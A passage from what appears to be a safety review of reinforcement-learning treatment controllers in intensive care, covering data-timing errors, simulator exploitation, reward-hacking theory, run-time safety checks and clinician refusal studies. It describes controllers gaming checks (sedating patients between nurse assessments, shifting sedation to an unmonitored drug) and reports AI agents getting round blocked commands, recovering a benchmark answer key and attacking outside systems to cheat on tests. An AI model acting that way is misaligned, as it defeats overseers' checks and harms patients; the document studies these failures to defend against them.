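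They first examined 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. To avoid the indexing error found in sepsis studies, they took each patient's state from the window before the one containing the action. But this can place a reading after the action it prompted. Suppose a nurse measures high glucose at 13:00 and raises the insulin at 13:14, and the window runs from noon to 16:00. The state comes from the morning, when glucose was normal, and the high reading goes into the next state. In the prepared record, the nurse appears to have raised insulin for a patient with normal glucose, whose glucose then went up. Even one-hour windows reversed more than 70% of the paired readings and responses in this way.

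The trial used 30 virtual patients from the UVA/Padova simulator, 18 for training, six for validation and six for testing. A reasonably good but imperfect policy stood in for the clinician and made decisions at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. Its records served as training data, either unprocessed or resampled. The researchers trained each algorithm 50 times on each version of the data and tested the resulting policies on the six test patients. The table gives the results for conservative Q-learning and a related method, implicit Q-learning. The baseline is the policy that produced the records.

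| Training data | Result in the simulator | Estimate from old records |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | Clearly better than the baseline | Fairly accurate |
| Resampled every 10 minutes | At best slightly better | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour windows | No better | Far too high |
| Four-hour windows | Worse | Far too high |

Policies trained on four-hour windows, the usual choice in sepsis research, did up to 60% worse than those trained on unprocessed data. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated that policies trained on windowed data would earn 1.5 to 3 times the baseline's return, but they only matched it or fell short. Nearly all the simulated patients treated by a simple imitation policy trained on windowed data reached an extreme glucose level that ended the episode.

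The evaluation missed the failure because it used the same distorted records as the training. Frost and colleagues could see it only because the simulator had its own equations and clock. Their result does not transfer directly to the AI Clinician, which chose among fixed dose levels and whose designers used importance sampling, because Frost and colleagues tested neither in the diabetes trial. The random intervals were also unrealistic, since nurses check unstable patients more often.

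A red team therefore needs a test environment that does not share the faults of the training data. Many clinical simulators do share them, because researchers train them on the same hospital records. *EHR-MPC* (2026) used a learned model of patients, a "digital twin", both to choose sepsis treatments and to evaluate them. The paper acknowledges that such results depend on how faithful the model is. It also tested the controller with a less accurate twin, which shows whether the controller can tolerate a poor model but not whether the better twin is right about patients. *Medical world models* (2026), a review, warns that a wrong simulator can amplify the bias that doctors' choices leave in the records. If early fluids look deadly in the records because sicker patients received them, a simulator trained on those records will predict too many deaths among patients who receive early fluids,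 and a policy that withholds them will pass the tests run in that simulator.

Equations from pharmacology and physiology are a more independent check, as are records from a hospital with different practices. Zhao recommends that stress tests also vary the assumed course of the illness, the strength of any unmeasured confounding, the mix of patients and the resources available. Zhao's aim is to find plausible failures, so a policy that does well under only one set of assumptions is suspect even if those assumptions are the most likely.

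### Exploiting the simulator

A policy trained extensively in a simulator may exploit errors in the simulator before those in the objective. Suppose the seizure simulator updates blood pressure once an hour. A policy could give a large dose of sedative just after each update and let it wear off before the next. The simulated pressure would never fall, although a real patient's would drop within minutes. The policy would score well on both the reward and the separate count of hours with low blood pressure.

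To find out whether the error is in the simulator or the objective, the team can replay the same doses in a second simulator with different equations or a shorter time step. If the policy's advantage disappears, the first simulator needs repair and the reward may be sound. If the advantage persists, the objective is more likely at fault. After repairing the simulator, the team has to rerun the search, because a search that finds an easy simulator error can settle there and miss other errors.

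Missing physiology causes the opposite problem. The fourth step cannot detect infection or delirium if the simulator omits them, but the team can still measure exposure to known risks. For example, any simulator that tracks the dose can record hours of deep sedation, and clinicians already know that infections become more common as those hours accumulate. Documentation errors and disagreements between clinicians are harder to replace with a count. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* deliberately leaves both out of its simulated clinics, and therefore limits its conclusions to how policies learn and how rewards should be designed. A red team should limit its conclusions in the same way. Finding a harmful policy that scores well in simulation is good reason to change the objective, but failing to find one does not establish that the controller is safe for patients.

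## Which shortcuts a hazard analysis can and cannot reach

The sedation shortcut is an easy test for STPA, FMEA and red-teaming because the seizure example started from that shortcut. Faults in published policies are a harder test because the designers of those policies were not trying to illustrate a fault.

### Five behaviours and the prompts that lead to them

The table lists four behaviours from published work on sepsis and ventilation, plus the blinded seizure detector, which is hypothetical. A standard prompt here means one of STPA's four types of unsafe command, a SHARD guideword such as "late", or FMEA's question of how a part could fail.

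| Behaviour | Does a standard prompt lead to it? | What must the team already know? | What test would expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden changes in vasopressor dose | Partly. "Incorrect" covers any wrong dose but does not suggest comparing consecutive doses | The drug wears off within minutes, so doctors change the dose gradually | Compare consecutive recommendations on old records |
| Rare treatments with inflated values | Only if the analysis covers training and release | Small groups of patients give extreme averages, and maximisation picks them out | Count the patients behind each recommendation, and compare estimates with the highest possible return |
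| Doses paired with measurements they have already affected (the indexing error) | Only if someone applies "early" or "late" to data preparation | The order of measurements and doses within each time window | Trace a sample of decisions back to the original timestamps |
| Ventilator breaths above 15 mL/kg | Yes. "Given when unsafe" leads straight to it | Very large breaths can injure the lungs | Plot how often the policy chooses each setting, and for which patients |
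| Sedation that silences the seizure detector | Partly. STPA asks about misleading feedback | Deep sedation can flatten the EEG | Lighten the sedation when it is safe and have a specialist read the EEG |

Hindsight probably makes these judgements too generous. Anyone who has read about the indexing error can see that "late" might have led an analyst to it. The York team applied "late" to its sepsis policy, but only to delivery of the drug.

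The large breaths are the easiest to find because the danger is visible in the command. The team can find them without knowing whether the policy chose them because of inflated values or a reward for quick changes in blood chemistry. Rare treatments and the indexing error are much harder to find, because each recommended dose can look ordinary and the mistake lies outside the bedside loop.

Red-teaming the objective would not necessarily expose those two kinds of policy, because neither would keep its advantage in a sound simulator. Clinicians who inspect the policy's most surprising recommendations are more likely to find the problem. Ji and colleagues, for example, found a treatment recommendation that was based on six patients.

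### Whether a second method fills the gaps

Each method has blind spots, so a team might use two. Several studies have compared STPA with another method on the same system, but none of those described here examined a learned policy's objective.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a car's collision-avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes if the driver does not respond. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Thirteen were on both lists, so the two methods together found 30. STPA missed eight of the hazards that FMEA found, so these results do not support its reputation, noted in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, for finding everything that older methods find and more.

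The difference may come partly from the analysts. One researcher carried out the STPA, and separate teams using the same method also disagree, as the English hospital teams did with FMEA. Separating the analysts' effect from the method's would take several teams for each method. The counts also depend on how finely the analysts divided the hazards, since two of the STPA hazards each matched two from FMEA. Sulaman and colleagues describe their comparison as qualitative and conclude that the methods gave similar results.

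A study of tomotherapy, a form of radiotherapy in which the beam circles the patient, is more favourable to STPA. *A system safety approach for tomographic treatment* (Yamaguchi and Thomas, 2019) compares its own STPA with an FMEA that another team published in 2013 and 2015. It reports 99 unsafe control actions and 10 causal scenarios from STPA, against 74 failure modes and 30 causes from FMEA. Unsafe control actions and failure modes are different things, so the higher count does not show that STPA found more hazards. The paper also gives an FMEA total of 104 failure modes, 74 of them from the two stages before treatment delivery. The comparison may therefore have left out the 30 from delivery, the stage the STPA emphasised.

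Thomas and Yamaguchi's best evidence concerns a single event, the treatment of the wrong patient. The FMEA attributed it to "lack of attention". The STPA gave five scenarios that could lead to it, including a late change to the schedule and an intercom connected to the wrong room. A hospital can act on these more easily than on a warning to pay attention. But the comparison was not neutral, because Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook and the FMEA was already published when he and Yamaguchi did their analysis.

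*A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* (Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) covers a newer machine that adjusts the beam as the tumour moves. The team used STPA alone, so the study does not test whether it outperforms FMEA, but it does show how quickly an STPA grows. The team derived 108 unsafe control actions and 595 causal scenarios from 21 control actions. Hospital staff rated how interesting each scenario was, and the team pursued 61. The criteria favoured novel problems, but the researchers acknowledge that recent experience with the machine influenced the ratings. Staff have no experience of a shortcut that a controller has yet to learn, so they could easily rate it as uninteresting.

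The team also treated the manufacturer's algorithms as closed boxes, which was reasonable for a hospital that could change only their settings. A hospital that did the same with a learned controller it had bought would leave the reward out of the analysis. Hindmarsh and colleagues estimate that an experienced team would need 200 to 250 hours for similar work, and accept that even their list of 595 scenarios may be incomplete.

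*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a joint test of STPA and SHARD. It analyzes a two-armed robot that would hold patients with limited upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. The analysis led the team to revise all 19 of its original requirements and add eight. Of these 27 requirements, the paper traces 13 to SHARD alone, seven to STPA alone and seven to both.

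The overlap is small mostly because of how the team divided the work. They applied SHARD to the whole procedure but used STPA only for mistakes by radiographers and patients, deliberately not repeating the technical faults, so the figures can't be used to compare how much each method finds. Stefanakos and colleagues also observe that SHARD depends on analysts thinking creatively about its guidewords. The coverage table shows the same dependence on prior knowledge.

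Other comparisons lean towards STPA but are not unanimous. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* prefers it to Functional Hazard Analysis, which examines how each function of a system could go wrong. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* cites two studies of autonomous ships that favoured STPA, but also a comparison of four methods on automatic brakes that found advantages and disadvantages in each. For a learned controller, a second method is likely to add entries to the list, but not necessarily the right ones, because neither STPA nor ordinary FMEA requires anyone to ask how the score could rise while the patient gets worse.

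### A constraint that covers every route

STPA has a stronger claim to completeness than a list of causes, however long, because it starts from losses. If every loss requires one of the hazards the team has named, and the system always satisfies the constraint against each hazard, then no loss can occur, even if the team failed to imagine some of the causes.

In the seizure example, one constraint is that deep sedation must have a current indication. The controller might violate it because the reward omits infection, because the sedative silences the detector, or because a high dose looked good in a few patients who survived by luck. Electrode noise might also raise the seizure count, or a pump might stick at a high rate. If the hospital can detect deep sedation that has no current indication and end it, it can stop the violation whatever the cause, including causes nobody has thought of,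 because they all lead to the same state.

The same reasoning applies to the hardest rows of the coverage table. A rule against leaving very low blood pressure untreated would flag a sepsis policy that withheld vasopressors because of misaligned records, even if the safety team had never heard of the indexing error. FMEA's list of parts would not protect against an error the team did not know about.

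The argument requires the named hazards to cover every loss, and the four in the seizure example do not. Some antiseizure drugs can damage the liver, so a controller could cause lasting injury with a high dose even while seizures were under control, sedation was light, blood pressure was normal and the staff had a clear view of the EEG. The team could add a hazard for toxic drug levels, but only if someone thought of it. Still, a short list of harmful states is easier to review than hundreds of possible causes, and a pharmacist would probably notice this omission quickly.

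### Harm in variables that nobody measures

No sensor measures "deep sedation without an indication", so the hospital has to enforce the constraint through something it can measure. A controller trained under that rule can score well by shifting the harm to where the rule doesn't measure it.

Suppose the hospital defines deep sedation by the sedative's infusion rate and allows no more than 5 units an hour without an indication. If the antiseizure drug also sedates at high doses, the controller could give 5 units of sedative an hour and a very large dose of the antiseizure drug. The patient would be unarousable and the detector would report no seizures, but the sedative infusion rate would stay within the limit.

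The hospital might instead have a nurse assess the patient's consciousness every four hours. If the sedative wears off within an hour and the controller's inputs include the time, the controller can sedate the patient deeply for three hours and then lighten the sedation for the assessment. This scores −4 over the four hours, whereas the antiseizure drug alone scores −16 because it leaves 4 seizure-minutes an hour. The nurse finds the patient awake at every assessment, even though the patient is in a coma for three-quarters of the day.

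A gap between assessments that matters little for random failures can matter a great deal when a learned controller is trained to maximise its score. A pump that sticks at a high rate does so regardless of the nurse's schedule, so an assessment every four hours would catch most long episodes. The controller would use the hours between assessments every time, because it could gain extra points under the rule then.

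Continuous monitoring would close this gap. The controller could still sedate the patient to just short of the monitor's limit, but probably less deeply than before. Better measurements reduce the possible harm, in some cases perhaps to a level too small to matter. The written constraint covers every route because it refers to the patient's condition, but the software rule that implements it covers only the routes that change the measurements.

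### When the score improves and the patient gets worse

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* states the general problem mathematically. It begins with a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the owner rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom, it never earns more by cleaning fewer rooms. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, it earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one.

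The paper's intuitive rule, drawn from such examples, is that a reward can leave things out if, together, they matter less than any single thing that remains. The seizure controller's reward badly fails this test, which would require infection, low blood pressure and days of lost consciousness together to matter less than one seizure-minute.

In the formal definition, $J_1(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the proxy, the reward used in training, and $J_2(\pi)$ is its expected return under the true objective. The pair of rewards is hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

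$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then improves the score but worsens the true outcome. A version of the seizure example with invented true values shows that the definition depends on which policies the set contains. This version treats each hour separately, and its repaired reward subtracts 8 points for deep sedation.

| Treatment | True value per hour | Original reward | Repaired reward |
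|---|---|---|---|
| None | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Antiseizure drug | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Deep sedation | −10 | 0 | −8 |

The original reward is hackable, since switching from the drug to deep sedation raises the reward by 4 and lowers the true value by 6. The repaired reward ranks the three treatments correctly, but it is still hackable once the set of policies includes random ones, and a policy in training often chooses partly at random. Suppose a policy gives the drug with a probability of 70% each hour and otherwise gives nothing. Its average is −8.8 on both the true scale and the repaired reward. Switching from this policy to constant deep sedation raises the repaired reward to −8 but lowers the true value to −10.

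The paper's first theorem shows that this is nearly unavoidable. It applies to any set that contains some policy and every small adjustment to its probabilities. Over such a set, a proxy that never misleads must either rank all the policies exactly as the true objective does or give them all the same score. The result still holds when we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible, or only policies with almost no randomness.

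The AI Clinician had 750 states and 25 actions, however, so the number of policies that always give the same treatment in the same state is finite, at most $25^{750}$ or about $10^{1048}$. A second theorem shows that for any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently, some proxy avoids every reversal without being constant or ranking the policies exactly as the true objective does.

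The theorem offers limited reassurance because it gives no way to find the proxy without knowing the true objective, which the designers do not know. The definition also allows a proxy to score two treatments equally when their true values differ. A reward of −4 for both the drug and deep sedation would be unhackable over the three fixed treatments in the table, because no switch between them raises the reward and lowers the true value, but it would not train a controller to choose the drug over deep sedation.

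The first theorem also does not mean that every clinical controller will harm its patients, because a reversal counts however small the harm and may involve policies that training never reaches. With the repaired reward, for example, the best policy gives the drug every hour, which is also best for the patient. The paper says that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Its theorems also assume a finite model whose state contains everything that affects what happens next, and hospital records rarely meet that condition.

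Designers cannot count on writing a perfect reward, so they have to limit the available policies or how hard they optimise. A safety constraint limits the policies. If the controller in the table can choose only between no treatment and the drug, its reward and the true value both rise with the probability of giving the drug, so no reversal is possible even with random policies. Clinicians would then have to order deep sedation themselves for the patients who need it.

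### Inventive agents and a choice of 25 doses

A controller's capabilities partly determine how likely it is to find an unlisted shortcut. The most inventive examples now come from AI agents, programs built on language models that can write code and use a computer. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reviews recent cases for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could escape human control. He finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. The evidence on whether they cheat more often is mixed, and on one benchmark more capable models cheated less.

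In several of his cases, an agent found another route after developers had closed one. When a team blocked certain commands for reaching GitHub, a site that stores program code, its agents tried other commands. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and recovered the answer key in two runs. Anthropic's researchers then found sixteen failed attempts as well. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked outside computer systems, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Written instructions had limited effect in earlier experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR reported cheating in 80% of attempts with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the designer intended.

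The review collects striking cases, mostly from programming tests, so it cannot show how common such behaviour is in general. Its one medical case, from 2018, is much simpler. A model trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays had learned to recognise hospitals where pneumonia was common, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero counts this as reward hacking, but it is closer to the shortcuts that come from misleading records, because the advantage disappeared with new data.

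A sepsis policy with 25 actions cannot do most of what these agents did. It cannot search for an answer key, alter the survival records or disable a monitor, and it can affect a sensor only through the patient's body. A fixed policy also cannot learn a way around a safeguard added after training unless someone retrains it. These limits make its commands much easier to analyse. A team can check each of the 25 actions against STPA's four types of unsafe command, which gives 100 combinations, but the team still has to supply the clinical contexts.

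Although there are only 25 actions, the 18 decisions in a 72-hour record allow about $10^{25}$ different sequences. A sequence may be harmful even when each dose in it is acceptable alone, as with the sudden changes in vasopressor dose.

Policy iteration will select a harmful sequence of doses if that sequence has the highest expected return under the AI Clinician's transition table, so finding it takes no inventiveness. The evidence from language-model agents is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for this kind of controller to find a shortcut, but it does show why blocking one shortcut may not be enough when developers retrain the controller.

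The comparison would change if a hospital let a language-model agent both choose the doses and write in the patient's record, because the agent could then enter an indication for deep sedation itself. The analysis would have to treat every entry the agent could make as a command, and a table of 25 doses would no longer cover everything the controller can do.

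## Safeguards for shortcuts that no list contains

A hospital can limit the controller's commands, let clinicians refuse them, or introduce the controller in stages and measure what happens to patients. These safeguards can protect patients from a shortcut that nobody predicted, but they rest on other assumptions, which a controller trained to maximise a score may break.

### Limits between the controller and the pump

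A run-time check is ordinary software between the controller and the pump. It compares each command with fixed rules and blocks or reduces any command that breaks them, regardless of how much reward the command would earn. Zhao argues that hard clinical exclusions should not exist only as large negative rewards, because optimisation can trade them away. The retrained AI Clinician, for example, still made nearly 19,000 unsafe decisions despite a 30-point penalty for each.

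Some training methods instead limit the expected amount of harm. Zhao warns that this may not be enough when a rare violation is severe. Suppose a hospital allows an average of two hours per patient of deep sedation without an indication. A controller could meet that limit by keeping one patient in 24 in a coma for 48 hours and sparing the other 23.

A limit on each command rules this out but can still permit a lot, as the hypothetical seizure controller shows. Deep sedation takes 10 units of sedative an hour, as in the FMEA example. The check now caps the infusion at 6 units an hour unless a clinician raises the cap. The patient has 4 seizure-minutes an hour on the antiseizure drug alone. The other figures are invented.

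| Treatment | Reported seizure-minutes per hour | Within the cap? | Sedative over 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antiseizure drug alone | 4 | Yes | 0 units |
| Drug plus 6 units of sedative an hour | 1 | Yes | 288 units |
| Drug plus 10 units of sedative an hour | 0 | No | 480 units |

The cap prevents the coma, but if the reward still counts only seizure-minutes, the controller scores best by holding the patient at 6 units for as long as it runs. The patient is drowsy instead of unarousable, which is an improvement, but receives more sedative in total than in a 24-hour coma (240 units). A second limit, on the daily total, would reduce this amount. The cap also blocks the coma when a patient in refractory convulsive status needs it, so the hospital needs someone who can raise the cap at any hour.

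A limit on the rate of change has a similar drawback. If the controller can raise the infusion by only 1 unit per hour, it cannot induce a coma suddenly, but it can still induce one over ten hours. A patient who needs the coma immediately would also have to wait ten hours.

The most general check compares each command with usual care and refers unusual ones to a clinician. It could catch any kind of strange treatment, but the result depends on how the check defines similar patients. Suppose doctors keep patients deeply sedated for 36 hours on average and are equally likely to start lightening the sedation in any hour. Each hour, they start lightening it for about 3% of these patients and continue it for the other 97%. A check that flags anything doctors do less than 5% of the time would flag the decision to lighten sedation but never the decision to continue it for another hour, however long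 the patient had been sedated.

The team could fix this by adding the hours already spent under sedation to the comparison, but only if they realised that duration matters. A comparison with usual care also misses any harmful treatment that is common.

*Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes a treatment policy with a rule-based safety gate of this general kind. The policy's safety rate was close to 100% in simulation, and the paper lists the gate's fixed clinical thresholds among the limitations. A gate can almost guarantee that no command breaks its thresholds, so a high safety rate is reassuring only if the thresholds are right.

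The team should also test the policy and the check together. A policy trained without the cap may repeatedly command 10 units, have the cap reduce the dose to 6, and reach states that were rare in its training data. Zhao argues more generally that a policy must stay accurate in the states its own actions produce.

### Thirty-eight doctors in a simulated ward

A clinician may still refuse a command that passes every limit. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested this with 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulation suite with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor before and after seeing a recommendation on a screen. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, but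 the doctors believed they came from an AI system that had been validated only on past data.

Four of the six recommendations were safe, and the first was always safe to establish some trust. The two unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses. In one scenario, the advice was to increase vasopressors sharply for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves and raised blood pressure. The researchers asked each doctor whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation.

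Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations (95% interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The 92% reported for unsafe advice in the paper's abstract also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the treatment. A senior colleague would probably have stopped it, though the study did not test this. About 13 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead without senior help, and about six with it.

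Junior doctors asked for a second opinion much more often than senior ones (70% versus 28%). In one unsafe scenario per doctor, the nurse made three scripted attempts to talk the doctor out of a correct refusal, and only two doctors, both junior, gave way. A hospital that relies on refusal therefore needs senior doctors available, especially at night.

The refusal rates would also make the system tiring in ordinary use. Suppose one recommendation in 100 is unsafe and doctors behave as they did in the simulation. Of 1,000 recommendations, they would refuse about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Fewer than 3% of their refusals would prevent an unsafe treatment. Doctors may have good reasons to refuse safe advice, since practice in sepsis varies widely, but they would see little evidence that refusing protects patients.

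The study probably made advice easier to refuse than it would be on a real ward. The doctors had no time pressure or competing patients, and a third of the advice they saw was unsafe. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that defining unsafe advice by extreme doses could inflate the refusal rate.

### What explanations add

The screen also explained each recommendation in four ways. It described how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, gave the predicted change in short-term mortality, ranked the five most important measurements, and showed the three most influential cases from the supposed training data. Festor and colleagues tracked the gaze of 19 of the doctors. The doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at the explanations or go back to the chart and the monitor.

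This is indirect evidence against relying on explanations as a safeguard. Every recommendation came with explanations, so the study cannot show how many unsafe doses the doctors would have stopped without them. A doctor may also have needed only a glance at an explanation.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) gave 24 intensive-care clinicians advice from a version of the AI Clinician. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in their decisions and in the tool's usefulness, but did not appear to change how often they followed the advice. Explanations could make a shortcut harder to stop if they raise clinicians' confidence without improving their decisions.

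Many of these clinicians followed one part of the advice, adjusted another or waited, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiation. A doctor using the seizure controller might give the extra sedative it recommends but hold back the antiseizure drug because of its effect on the liver. The patient would then receive a combination that neither the policy nor the doctor would have chosen alone, and that no earlier evaluation had covered.

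*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* starts from hazards in the clinician's use of the software. Its STPA identified five hazards, 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios, from which the researchers derived six design guidelines. For example, clinicians should be able to ask for more explanation, and the screen should show when explanations conflict. The researchers deliberately excluded failures of the algorithm from the analysis.

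The researchers tested the idea of conflicting explanations on 40 images of moles and melanomas. They used two common methods to highlight the parts of each image that influenced the diagnosis, then measured the overlap between the highlighted areas on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). The average was 0.13, with little variation. They treat 0.4 or less as low agreement and propose warning the clinician in such cases, but nearly every image would then trigger a warning, and clinicians would soon learn to ignore it. Their example of a useful warning, an atypical mole with a score of 0.363, had far better agreement than most of the images.

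The paper also notes that several methods can give the same explanation of faulty reasoning, which limits their use against shortcuts. Every method might correctly show that the seizure controller chose the sedative because it lowers the seizure count, but the patient would still be in an unnecessary coma. No clinicians have yet tried the interface in a study. The work also concerns diagnosis, where a later biopsy can often show who was right, while doctors seldom get such an answer about a dose.

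### Refusing advice that seems to work

A doctor can recognise an absurd dose by comparing it with the usual range and the patient's current readings. A shortcut may not stand out in this comparison. Suppose the seizure controller raises the sedative by one unit an hour. Each increase is within the limits, and the display shows fewer seizures after each one. By the time the patient is deeply sedated, the display has shown no seizures for hours, and the only recommendation the doctor can still refuse is to continue the treatment.

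Refusing the controller's advice now looks like the dangerous choice. A seizure after the doctor lightens the sedation would have an obvious cause, while pneumonia four days after the doctor leaves it alone would look like a common complication of intensive care. This second harm is delayed and uncertain, and the controller's display doesn't show it. The 83% refusal rate for extreme doses therefore probably overestimates how often doctors would refuse advice based on shortcuts of this kind. Festor and colleagues asked for one decision per patient, so their study could not include advice that became harmful gradually.

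Researchers could test this in the same simulation suite by showing doctors several hours of apparently good seizure control under deepening sedation and counting how many ask whether the patient still needs the sedation.

A hospital could also change the default so that deep sedation lapses after 12 hours unless a clinician records a current reason to continue. The clinician would get a call before the dose falls. They would then have to justify prolonging the coma, rather than having to justify interrupting it while the patient's numbers look good. A hurried clinician might still renew the sedation automatically, so someone should check how often renewals follow a real examination.

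Refusal is a limited safeguard because researchers hope these policies will improve on usual care. A better policy must sometimes recommend what doctors would not have done. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". Doctors who refuse everything unfamiliar will block useful advice along with harmful advice, and only evidence from patients can distinguish the two.

### Running silently beside clinicians

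A silent trial can provide the first evidence from a live hospital without changing anyone's treatment. University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care* (2026) describes this kind of trial, in which a model runs in the background without influencing decisions, as a key initial step.

Silent running is a good test for misleading records. A live system receives each measurement when staff enter it, so a policy that relied on readings taken after the dose, or on a report written the next morning, loses that advantage at once. The team can also use silent running to find missing data, wrong units and recommendations that arrive too late to use.

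A trial that records the controller's recommendations without carrying them out is a weaker test for shortcuts that the controller creates by its own actions. If the seizure controller recommends deep sedation at noon and the doctors continue with the antiseizure drug, the one o'clock readings show the effect of the drug. The EEG never goes flat, so nobody learns that the sedative can hide seizures from the detector. The team would still see the recommendation. If the controller repeatedly advised a coma for patients with 4 seizure-minutes an hour, a neurologist could object before any patient was put into one. For patients whom doctors had already sedated, the team could check whether the controller ever advised waking them.

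The AI Clinician has gone through this stage. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is the protocol for an observational study in four intensive care units at two NHS trusts. Its aims include confirming that the software is robust and technically reliable. According to MedPath, a trial registry site, the researchers planned to withhold the results from the clinicians on duty and compare those clinicians' decisions with the system's. They instead showed off-duty intensive-care doctors batches of patient data with identities concealed.

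The next stage, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, would run the system in real time at the bedside in four units to test feasibility before a large randomised trial. It would have an estimated 64 participants, patients and doctors combined. A registry copy from 2026 still listed it as not yet enrolling, although the original paper appeared in 2018. The study sensibly excludes patients who are not for full active treatment, so its results will not show how the policy behaves when doctors have decided to limit care, which is one of the situations where the policy's training records were most misleading.

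### Trials with outcomes outside the reward

No learned policy in the intensive-care literature covered here has shown better patient outcomes in a controlled trial. Otten and colleagues found none in their review, and Roggeveen, Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, describe bedside advice from such policies as still far from reality. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, note that most studies of AI in the field develop models instead of testing them prospectively. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found that prospective trials in people are also rare in the rest of healthcare.

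Insulin dosing has gone furthest toward clinical use. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, published in 2023, moved a learned policy from simulation to a trial in 16 hospital patients. Their average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, with no severe low glucose. The trial had no comparison group, and glucose often improves in hospital once staff control meals and adjust insulin. The policy also learned from rewards based on glucose, so a trial with glucose as its main outcome could not reveal a harm that the reward left out.

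*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger test. For five days, 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three Chinese hospitals were randomly assigned to receive insulin doses either recommended by an AI system or chosen by senior physicians. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as driven by machine learning, a wider category than reinforcement learning.

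Patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, against 73.6% in the physicians' group. The difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a shortfall of up to 6 points, so the AI system was non-inferior by that standard, but the trial did not show that it was better.

Other trials could copy the way this design separated the readings used for dosing from those used to measure the outcome. Dosing relied on finger-prick readings before meals and at bedtime, while a continuous monitor measured the outcome. Physicians did not use the monitor's readings to choose treatment. A system that kept glucose normal only around the finger-prick times would therefore have done badly. The same separation would help in a trial of the seizure controller, which could use full EEGs read by specialists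 who do not know each patient's group.

A separate sensor still measures the same quantity, so it cannot reveal harms that this quantity does not capture. To detect those, the seizure trial would need to measure outcomes such as infections, days awake and ability to live independently afterwards. It would need roughly 680 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in infections from 10% to 15%. In the insulin trial, none of the 75 patients in the AI group had severe low glucose, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

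Physicians adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations. The recommendations may well have been good, but with only eight not adopted, the trial provides little evidence about whether physicians would catch a bad one. Rodrigues and colleagues searched the literature to July 2026 and found only seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin dosing. Most were small and short, and one had six participants.

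Evidence from a trial can also become outdated. Zhao recommends that hospitals keep monitoring the controller's actions, patients' outcomes and clinicians' overrides after launch, and reconsider or withdraw the policy if these change materially. For the seizure controller, a steady rise in hours of deep sedation would be a useful warning even if the seizure count were very low.

### What regulators require

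Several sets of rules require some form of risk analysis before a clinical controller goes into use. ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. In England, the NHS standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. The EU AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk.

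| Rules | Main requirement | What they require about the training objective |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Identify hazards, control the risks and keep checking after release | Nothing specific |
| DCB0129 | The manufacturer keeps a hazard log and writes a clinical safety case | Nothing specific |
| DCB0160 | The deploying organisation does the same for local use | Nothing specific |
| FDA draft guidance | Describe the data, the training, the performance and the risks | A description of training, with the loss function as one example |
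| EU AI Act | Manage risks, govern data, keep records and provide human oversight | A record of what the system is designed to optimise for |

None of these documents explicitly requires a manufacturer to analyse how a controller could score well while the patient does badly. The FDA draft and the EU Act come closest, but a manufacturer could satisfy both with the sentence "the controller minimises detected seizure-minutes". That sentence is accurate, but an assessor would not learn from it that sedation can also lower the count unless they asked what else does.

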